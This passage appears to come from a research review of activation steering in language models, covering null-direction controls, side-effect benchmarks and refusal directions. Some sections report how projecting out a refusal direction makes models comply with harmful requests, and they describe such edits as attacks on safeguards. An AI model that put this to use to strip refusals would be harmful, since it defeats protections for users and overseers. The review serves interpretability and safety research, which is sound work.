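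The real direction raised the score by 4.23. They compared it with 960 null directions, 320 from each family:

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the real one | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Random within the top 8 principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
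| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

With a threshold of 0.01, the real direction beat the first two families but narrowly failed to beat the third. It would have passed if no more than two shuffled directions had beaten it, but four of them did.

The purely random directions also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the real direction's effect. If the model responded linearly, pushes in opposite directions would cancel and the average would be close to zero. This part of the effect therefore seems to come from the disturbance itself, which could not have been detected by comparing only with the unedited model.

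### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

The four shuffled directions that beat the real one had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. To see how this can happen, suppose every pair of examples has the same activation difference, d. Flipping some of the signs and averaging gives a shorter vector that still points along d or −d. Matching its strength to the real direction's then restores the lost length. About half of the shuffled directions would be identical to the real one, so the real direction could never pass the test, however well it represented sycophancy.

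Real differences vary, so the resemblance is only partial. If u is the real direction and dᵢ the difference for pair i, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = √(mean of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(mean of |dᵢ|²)

For example, if half the differences are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), then u = (1, 0) and A = 1/√2 = 0.71. Adding pairs doesn't reduce A, because averaging shrinks the whole vector as fast as the part along u. For the anti-sycophancy direction, A is 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, all from related Qwen models, the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

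The control is therefore hardest to pass for directions built from consistent differences, which tend to be the ones that steer well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between paired activations point the same way. In the frontier study, Raj found that shuffled directions had almost no effect on average, yet the real direction beat the 97.5th percentile of their effects in only 53–96% of edits, depending on the model. The resemblance between shuffled and real directions may also help explain this result.

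Luo and colleagues don't conclude that the shuffled test is invalid, and they let its negative result stand. The test's p-value depends on a different condition, exchangeability, which requires that swapping the labels within a pair makes no difference when the intended association is absent. The resemblance does limit what the test can distinguish, so failing it doesn't mean that unrelated directions work as well as the real one.

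But directions far from the original can work nearly as well. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 null directions by their cosine with the real direction, and found that those around 0.3 had 73% of its effect and those around 0.5 had 85%. KL matching probably contributes to this. If the other components of a vector barely affect unrelated text, the search lengthens the whole vector and restores much of its component along the real direction. The grouping also mixes three families of null directions and covers one behaviour at one layer, and Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that adding a random perpendicular component to a vector for a personality trait barely changed its effect. Even if a direction clearly outperforms null directions, this doesn't show that it is the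 only one that works, or where the model represents the behaviour.

### Can anything pass?

A negative result means little if no direction could have passed the test. Luo and colleagues therefore ran positive controls on Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with one direction for continuing English text in French and another for making text less toxic. They used 512 test items and 999 null directions per family. To pass, a direction had to beat all three null families on its average effect and on its effect near the bottom of the range. The French direction passed in both models, but the toxicity direction passed only in DeepSeek.

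None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10. In the usual form of this analysis, that value allows the odds of one labelling over the other to reach 1.1 to 1, or about 52% against 48%. A small departure from exchangeability could therefore overturn the results.

The positive controls also shuffled labels differently. In each block of 16 pairs, exactly eight kept their labels and eight had them reversed, so anything common to all the differences cancelled out. In the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1), every direction produced by this shuffling is perpendicular to the real one. The passes show that a strict test can be passed, but not that the anti-sycophancy direction could have passed the version used on it.

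### Properties that come with the label

Comparing a direction with null directions can't reveal a confound that always accompanies the behaviour. In the examples behind the anti-sycophancy direction, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". On such questions, a direction for saying "No" would reduce measured sycophancy more than random directions would, even if it didn't represent sycophancy.

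Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this kind of confound by changing the answer format after building the direction. Their questions about social norms used A for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". When they reassigned the letters so that A meant "normal", B "expected" and C "taboo", the edit still moved the model towards the original letters, by 3.07 on a log-likelihood scale, and away from the intended meaning, by 0.97. They had already subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length, so a random control would not have revealed the problem. On another dataset about social norms, the edits moved the model more towards the intended meaning than towards the original letters.

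A confound can also be a broader concept. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces, and used each as the control for the other. In three open models, prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, but either vector moved both scores in the same way. Sometimes the two vectors produced word-for-word identical replies. They mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5–8% of their squared length distinguished one framework from the other. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, did move the model in different directions, which shows that the test can detect a difference.

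Researchers can sometimes test a suspected confound directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether a model notices when researchers add a concept vector to its activations. The vectors might simply have made the model more likely to say "yes", so the researchers also added them during unrelated questions to which it normally answered "no", and found that it did not say "yes" more often.

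### What "steering worked" can mean

The 4.23-point gain is an average, and some prompts moved the wrong way. Luo and colleagues also looked at the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile, which was −1.5. On this measure, the real direction failed against all three null families. Its p-value against random directions was 0.97, which implies that nearly all of them did better. Luo and colleagues caution that they don't know how often this test would recognise a good direction. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also found many datasets in which almost half of the inputs moved against the intended direction.

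Reversing the sign gave clearer evidence. Steering in the opposite direction changed the score by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to the original effect. The part of the effect that depends on the sign (half the difference between the two effects) is 4.07, while the part that doesn't (half their sum) is only 0.17. Generic disturbance can't explain this, although a preference for "No" could.

Transfer to new data was much weaker. On 1,024 questions built from factual claims, Qwen's average score rose by 0.37, but its accuracy did not clearly improve. DeepSeek showed no reliable transfer on either measure, and in Gemma 3 27B the score moved the wrong way.

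Luo and colleagues then presented 64 facts to Qwen and DeepSeek twice, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, the edit raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests the edit did more to make the model contradict users than to make it accurate. In the fourth, with Qwen, the score improved, but the number of correct answers to mistaken users fell from 51 to 50.

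On free-form answers, DeepSeek passed and Qwen failed, the reverse of the result on scored answers. Three people rated the replies. When users were mistaken, DeepSeek gave the correct fact 11 more times out of 64, while Qwen did so only once more. Nearly all replies hit a 64-token limit, so the result is weak evidence about longer conversations. Luo and colleagues had also planned to use a language model as a judge, but its agreement with the human ratings was 0.56, below the 0.80 minimum they had set, so they treated its grades as descriptive only.

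## How much else changes when one behaviour is steered, and why?

Comparing an edit with null directions shows whether its effect on the target behaviour depends on the direction, but not what else the edit changes. A direction that outperforms every null direction can still have large side effects. Researchers measure these by steering one behaviour and scoring many others. Three groups have done this on a large scale in small open models, and all three found that side effects are common.

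### Side effects on safety-related behaviour

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark they later renamed SteeringSafety. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then scored each edited model on behaviours they had not tried to change, including sycophancy, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

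Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes:

entanglement = √[(1/m) Σ (steered score − original score)²]

The sum runs over the m datasets that don't test the steered behaviour. If the scores on five such datasets change by −10, −1, 0, 0 and +2 percentage points, the entanglement is √(105/5) = 4.6 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it gives most of the weight to the largest changes. Here the 10-point loss accounts for 95% of the sum.

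Each column in the table below is a steered behaviour. Each cell gives the entanglement in percentage points across five steering methods and three models, followed by the share that comes from scores getting worse. Political views are left out because neither direction counts as worse.

| Measured behaviour | Refusing less | Hallucinating less | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour, such as sycophancy | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
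| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Misconceptions and distorting a user's meaning | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Social bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Overall, harmful changes make up 84.3% of the measured entanglement. This is a share of squared change, not of the number of side effects. Of 990 scores, 515 got worse, 343 improved and 132 stayed the same. The harmful changes were also larger than the beneficial ones.

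Edits against refusal account for about 72% of the total, calculated by squaring the figures in the table, and their effect on social behaviour alone accounts for 37%. Such edits amount to an attack on the model's safeguards. Siu and colleagues included them because researchers mostly use these methods to remove refusals, and because steering towards refusal tends to make a model refuse everything. Without the refusal edits, the harmful share would still be about 78%, so edits meant to make a model safer also did more harm than good to other behaviours.

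Reasoning barely changed on multiple-choice tests, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects. However, the frontier study found that edits that looked safe on such tests could still damage a model's ability to work through maths problems.

Some of the smaller figures may be noise, because each social behaviour had only about 110 prompts. If an edit changed one answer in ten, and each change was equally likely to be better or worse, the measured effect would still typically be about 3 points in either direction. The 3.7 points for bias edits could therefore be noise, but the 12.9 points for refusal edits are far too large. Noise would also make about 50% of the changes harmful, and the harmful shares for social behaviour under hallucination and bias edits (62% and 67%) are closer to 50% than to 99%.

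### The same target, different side effects

Two of the five methods project out a difference in means, and one of these, ACE, then restores the component to its average on examples without the behaviour. The other three, contrastive activation addition (CAA), PCA and LAT, add a direction. PCA uses the first principal component of the activations, and LAT uses the first principal component of differences between randomly paired activations.

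To compare them, Siu and colleagues divided each method's effectiveness by its entanglement. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, so raising a score from 60% to 70% counts as 25%. The ratios, in the order Gemma, Llama, Qwen, were:

| Method | Refusing less | Hallucinating less | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, projected out | –, 6.7, 4.6 | −0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | 5.2, 5.6, 6.9 |
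| ACE | 6.0, 7.9, 9.7 | −1.0, 0.3, 1.2 | 2.0, 4.2, 2.2 |
| CAA | 0.0, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.4, 4.3, −0.1 |
| PCA | −0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | −0.8, 1.8, 0.6 | 1.8, 2.1, 5.3 |
| LAT | −0.7, −0.3, 0.3 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.9 | 7.1, 1.4, 8.4 |

An edit can have a high ratio of effectiveness to entanglement without being useful. The bias edits have some of the highest ratios, but all of them achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement. An edit with 4% effectiveness and 0.5% entanglement has a ratio of 8, while one with 60% effectiveness and 10% entanglement has a ratio of 6.

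The ratios for refusal are low partly because Siu and colleagues rejected any edit whose KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. In Gemma, no difference-in-means edit against refusal met this limit, so that figure is missing. In Llama, the best PCA edit that met it made the model comply with only 7% of harmful validation prompts, compared with 52% without the safeguard. But removing the safeguard often more than doubled the entanglement.

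Even for a single target, side effects varied with the method and the model. Steering Llama against unsupported claims with PCA also reduced its contradictions of a text it had just read, whereas steering with CAA increased them. Edits against such contradictions moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues also steered Llama towards better moral judgement with CAA and ACE, and both edits made its answers more biased. They suggest superposition as a possible cause of these patterns, but they did not isolate the features involved.

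### Is prompting more selective?

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested whether some ways of changing a model's behaviour cause more side effects than others. They used a benchmark called SteerScope to compare 23 methods, most of them activation edits, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its replies. For the main prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short instruction telling the model to do this.

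Their 15 metrics include one for how clearly the reply expresses the concept and eleven for side effects. The other three measure how well each method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data. The side-effect metrics cover fluency, relevance to the user's request, knowledge, language understanding, maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and wrongful refusals. Yang and colleagues combined them into one score:

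composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on metric j ÷ range of metric j)

In both models, every activation method that raised concept expression more than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. One example is A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. At its best overall setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, on a scale from 0 to 2. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning the eleven metrics fell by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges.

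A smaller comparison on the 2B model shows what prompting preserves. Yang and colleagues tested 50 concepts in English and in four other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), using a language model to grade each reply from 0 to 2. The first number in each cell is for English and the second is the average for the other languages:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
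|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.32, 0.56 | 0.21, 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

Successful steering usually reduces relevance somewhat, because a reply that has to mention an unrelated concept addresses the request less directly. But in English, RePS lost more than four times as much relevance as prompting, even though both expressed the concept about equally strongly. Difference in means had the same effect on the target in every language, but its side effects more than doubled outside English. Testing only in English would have underestimated these side effects.

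Weak edits sometimes improved other abilities. Adding small amounts of some directions to the 2B model's activations raised its scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and reversing the sign removed or reversed the gain. The effect of a generic disturbance would not depend on the sign in this way, so these side effects seem to come from the specific directions used.

### What combined scores and small models leave uncertain

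SteerScope and SteeringSafety summarise side effects in ways that can lead to opposite conclusions. SteerScope averages the changes across metrics, so an unrelated gain can cancel out a serious loss of safety. SteeringSafety uses their root mean square, which shows that something changed but not whether it changed for the better. Suppose an edit raises the success rate of jailbreaks by 33 percentage points and leaves the other ten metrics unchanged. The average is a loss of 3 points, and the root mean square is 10. If the edit also improves another metric by 33 points, the average becomes zero and the root mean square rises to 14.

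Yang and colleagues tested whether their result depended on weighting the eleven metrics equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. The overall result is therefore robust to the choice of weights, but a developer who cares about only one or two side effects may find an activation method that does better than prompting.

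Which method looks safest also depends on the metric. Rankings of the methods by different side effects agreed only partly, especially on the 2B model. The ranking by wrongful refusals had weak or negative correlations with most of the others. An edit that makes a model more compliant would reduce wrongful refusals but also make jailbreaks easier.

It is less clear how far these results extend beyond small models. Siu and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and at every size refusal edits had their largest side effects on social behaviour. This is some evidence that the pattern is stable, but only within one model family and a narrow range of sizes. They also limited replies to 64 tokens and didn't let the models reason first, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

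The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues made every single-layer edit at layer 20, because several of the trained methods had been developed there. That is about halfway through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model, and steering usually works best near the middle. Tuning the layer for each method might reduce the gap with prompting. The comparison also uses the same kind of concepts as AxBench, so it gives little evidence about behaviours such as sycophancy.

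### Sixty-seven behaviours on three models

Existing test sets cover only a few behaviours, and different tests use different scales. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues wrote a fixed list of 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to detecting harmful intent, and measured how steering each one affected all the others. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with difference-in-means directions. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and they counted only those as sources of side effects.

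For each direction, they found the range of strengths over which the model still wrote coherent text. They then generated replies to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, with four samples at each. The prompts ranged from vague requests and coding problems to angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a side effect can only appear where the behaviour has a chance to. A separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

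effect = (width of the range of strengths) × (average slope of score j against strength)

If the range is 4 units wide and the score rises by 0.05 per unit, the effect is 0.2 points. Filling in the whole matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, an average of 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median size was 0.20–0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not alone explain the side effects. Some behaviours were much easier to isolate than others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

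Most of these effects followed one pattern, which accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. At one end are terse replies, and at the other are elaborate ones with more explanation, more structure and more initiative. A single pattern of this kind means that the effect of steering i on j is approximately a product:

effect of i on j ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much steering behaviour i makes replies more elaborate, and bⱼ is how much the score for behaviour j rises as replies become more elaborate. We could then predict thousands of side effects from two numbers per behaviour.

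Ong and colleagues found that reply length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so a judge that gives longer replies higher scores on many behaviours would account for only a small part of them. The main pattern in unedited replies explained only 9–10% of the variance. The steering itself therefore seems to produce most of the main pattern in the side effects. About half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same after they removed this pattern, so it doesn't explain all of them.

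The scores depend heavily on language models as judges. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours. The matrix is therefore good evidence of how edits change the way a judge model rates replies, but weaker evidence of what a person would notice.

### Why similarity can't predict opposite effects

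The effect of steering one behaviour on a second often differs from the effect of steering the second on the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

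If steering along direction A has an effect of +1 on B, and steering along direction B has an effect of −1 on A, no symmetric similarity score (any function f for which f(A, B) = f(B, A)) can predict both signs. The cosine between A and B, for example, is the same in either order, so a forecast based on it alone is the same for both effects and gets at least one sign wrong.

The difference between reading and writing vectors shows how opposite effects can arise. Suppose that steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), and later layers read thoroughness along (1, −1). Steering towards disclosing uncertainty adds (0, 1), and later layers read it along (1, 1). The four effects are then:

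| Steered behaviour | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on disclosing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0)·(1, −1) = 1 | (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1 | (0, 1)·(1, 1) = 1 |

Each edit raises its target behaviour by 1, but their effects on each other's target behaviour have opposite signs. The steering vectors are perpendicular, so someone relying on their cosine similarity would have expected no side effects.

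Symmetry is only part of the problem with cosines, though. If 18–26% of mutual pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric score could still get 87–91% of the signs across all mutual pairs right. But the cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on held-out behaviours, and the best of five alternative versions explained 23%. Most of the failure must come from something else, such as what happens between the edited layer and the output.

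It is especially risky to assume that a new steering direction is safe if it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, as developers sometimes do. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the cosine of the two directions and the measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine is no evidence that steering will leave refusal intact.

### Overlapping subspaces and the final decision

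Sharma and colleagues tried to explain side effects by how much the activation subspaces for two behaviours overlap and how close the edited subspace lies to the one that carries the final decision. In their main experiment, the behaviours were refusals of five kinds of request, such as requests for copyrighted material or help with a scam. They ran each request once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, then used PCA on the differences between the activations to find a two-dimensional subspace for each kind of request.

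Principal angles describe how two subspaces are placed relative to each other. The smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other is the first principal angle. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair. For two subspaces of rank k, the overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ

For example, let plane A contain the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and plane B contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The planes share their first direction, so the first angle is 0° and its cosine is 1. The remaining directions have a dot product of 0.6, which gives an angle of about 53°. The overlap is (1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.68, on a scale from 0 for completely perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones. On average, projecting out plane A removes 68% of the squared length of a vector in plane B.

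Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed the part of the activations that tracked the model's overall decision to refuse or comply, because otherwise all five categories looked alike. They measured this decision with a margin:

margin = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

The decision subspace consists of the two principal components, computed from all categories together, that correlate most strongly with the margin. After this subspace was removed, the average overlap between categories was still 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 0.0005 for random planes.

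Overlap alone predicted side effects poorly. Some pairs of categories with high overlap barely affected each other, and some with low overlap affected each other strongly. Overlap is also a symmetric measure, so it can't capture differences in effect between the two directions. In Gemma 2 9B, projecting out the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual or harmful requests, but the reverse edits had little effect.

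Sharma and colleagues explain the difference by decision coupling, the angle between the edited behaviour's subspace and the decision subspace. A smaller angle means stronger coupling. In the example with two planes, suppose refusal depends on an activation's component along (0, 0.6, 0.8). For the activation (0, 3, 4), this component is 5. Projecting out plane A leaves (0, 0, 4) and reduces the component to 3.2, while projecting out plane B reduces it to 0. The overlap is 0.68 whichever plane we edit, but editing plane B has a much larger effect because that plane contains the decision direction. In the experiments, strong side effects also occurred mainly when overlap was high and the edited subspace was close to the decision subspace.

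In the three smaller models, projecting out one category's subspace changed the margins for other categories, on average, 91–96% as much as the margin for its own. In Llama, the margins for other categories changed by an average of 3.71, enough to change the odds of refusing rather than complying by a factor of about 40. Projecting out random subspaces, a weak control, had effects 147 to 319 times smaller.

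Two features of the design make a large spread likely. First, Sharma and colleagues removed the decision subspace before measuring overlap, but they used the original subspaces for the edits. Those subspaces came from contrasts between refusing and complying, so projecting one out probably removed some of the signal that all five categories share. Second, they measured every side effect by the change in the refuse-or-comply margin, which an edit close to the decision subspace would be expected to change for any request. Decision coupling is therefore a plausible explanation of why refusal edits spread to other refusals, but we can't tell from these results whether it also explains effects on honesty, style or knowledge.

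How well overlap predicted side effects varied among the larger models. Its correlation with the size of side effects was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, so it explained about 12% and 4% of the variance. Mistral Small 24B showed a completely different pattern. Overlap can suggest which pairs of behaviours to test, but the side effects still have to be measured.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

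A better forecast has to follow the edit through the layers after it. Ong and colleagues built one that never runs the edited model. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies per model and recorded the activations at two layers, one where they planned to steer and another four or five layers later. They used these replies to train two things:

- a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one
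- a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activation

If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, the forecast of its effect on behaviour j is

forecast = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Suppose the steering direction for behaviour A is (1, 0) and the probe for behaviour B is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so comparing them directly would predict no side effect. But if the intermediate layers, represented by W, turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5), the probe detects part of the edit and the forecast is 0.5. The forecast for steering A and measuring B can differ from the forecast for steering B and measuring A, because each uses a different steering direction and probe. Side effects can also be forecast on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since those behaviours need only a probe.

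To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out each steered behaviour in turn and compared the forecast ranking of its side effects with the measured one. They did this only for the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. The average rank correlations were:

| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
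| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe and W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe and the real change in activation | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour's measured effects | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeating the measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beat the cosine in every model, and using W improved on the probe alone. The forecast still falls far short of the agreement between two sets of measurements. Replacing the predicted change in activation with the real one, which requires running the edit, helped only in Gemma 3 12B. The probes are therefore the main source of error. They are trained on ordinary replies, so they may also respond to properties that often accompany the behaviour. W has a similar weakness because it captures which activations usually occur together, not what an edit causes.

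The forecast is more useful for predicting the sign of a side effect. Ong and colleagues selected the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects and checked whether each behaviour rose or fell as predicted. The forecast was right for 68–78% of these pairs, while always guessing the more common sign was right for 50–58%.

A simpler rule worked better for predicting the size of a side effect. The behaviours that had changed most when researchers steered other things were also the most likely to change again. Using this rule requires earlier measurements on the same model. A developer who has them can use the rule to choose which behaviours to test first, and the forecast to predict whether each will rise or fall. But the forecast got roughly a quarter of the flagged signs wrong, so the developer would still have to run the edited model before relying on it.

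## Do refusal, sycophancy and broad misalignment have directions of their own?

If a behaviour had a direction of its own, adding the direction would produce the behaviour, removing it would stop the behaviour, and neither edit would change much else. Researchers have run versions of these tests on refusal, sycophancy and the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Refusal comes closest to passing all three. For the other two, they have found directions that produce the behaviour, but none whose removal from a finished model reliably stops it.

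### Sufficient and necessary directions

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the model show the behaviour when it otherwise wouldn't. It is necessary if projecting it out stops the behaviour. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a sycophantic activation has a component of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂, while a neutral activation has 0 along both. Later layers produce sycophancy when the two components sum to more than some threshold.

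| Threshold | Sycophantic activation, no edit | Same, v₁ projected out | Neutral activation, 2v₁ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, sycophantic | 1, sycophantic | 2, sycophantic |
| 1.5 | 2, sycophantic | 1, neutral | 2, sycophantic |

With a threshold of 0.5, v₁ is sufficient but not necessary, because v₂ alone still exceeds the threshold. The signal is redundant, since the activation carries more of it than the later layers need. With a threshold of 1.5, v₁ and v₂ are each sufficient and necessary, so a direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does.

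The two tests would agree if later layers responded linearly. If the strength of sycophancy were the sum of the two components, v₁ would account for half of it whether we added or removed v₁. A large gap between the tests suggests that there is a non-linear step, such as a threshold, or that the tests use different scales.

### Refusal

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the direction was the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Without an edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and few of 100 harmless ones. Projecting out the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless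 ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues chose each direction from a set of candidates, one for every layer and token position they considered, based on how well it did on these two tests with other prompts. They describe the result as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction. Removing the direction also did not always stop refusals. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests in one benchmark without its default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines, and to 23% with it.

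The side effects they measured were small. In 11 of the 13 models, scores on tests of knowledge, science and maths stayed within the margin of error. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. It includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Arditi and colleagues did not test moral judgement or sycophancy, where the SteeringSafety benchmark later found the largest side effects of refusal edits.

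It is also unclear whether the direction represents refusal or harmfulness, because the harmful instructions were the ones the models refused, and a difference in means can't separate the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" or "danger" might be a better name. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025, finding a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Some prompts that trick a model into complying suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

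Other work has found many directions that control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, …, bₖ such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is a cone. For k = 2 it is a quarter of a plane, and its two edges are perpendicular to each other. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. The toy example with a threshold of 1.5 shows how this can happen: perpendicular directions can each pass both tests if refusal depends on their sum.

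Different reasons for refusing also produce different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 of them, for cases ranging from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between any two was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect. The researchers selected test prompts so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering with any of the directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human.

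Removing directions gave different results. Projecting out any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, but projecting out a direction computed from all the categories together stopped 81%. The combined direction also stopped more refusals than any single one in Llama 3 8B (70% against 14–39%) and Qwen 7B (87% against 1–74%), though the gap varied widely in Qwen. A likely reason is that averaging over many kinds of refusal cancels what is specific to each and leaves what they share. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, so poor estimates may also explain some of the failures.

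The best evidence that a single number can carry refusal comes from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the coordinate v·h, where v is the refusal direction at layer 15. First they identified the 3,000 connections between earlier components of the model that contribute most to this coordinate, out of about 261,000. They then disrupted those connections by giving them the values from a run with the refusal direction projected out at every layer, and measured the log-odds of a refusal on 64 harmful prompts:

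| Condition | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| No edit | 4.94 |
| Random connections disrupted | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected connections disrupted | −9.73 |
| Same, with only the coordinate restored at layer 15 | 4.10 |
| Same, with the whole activation restored at layer 15 | 4.94 |

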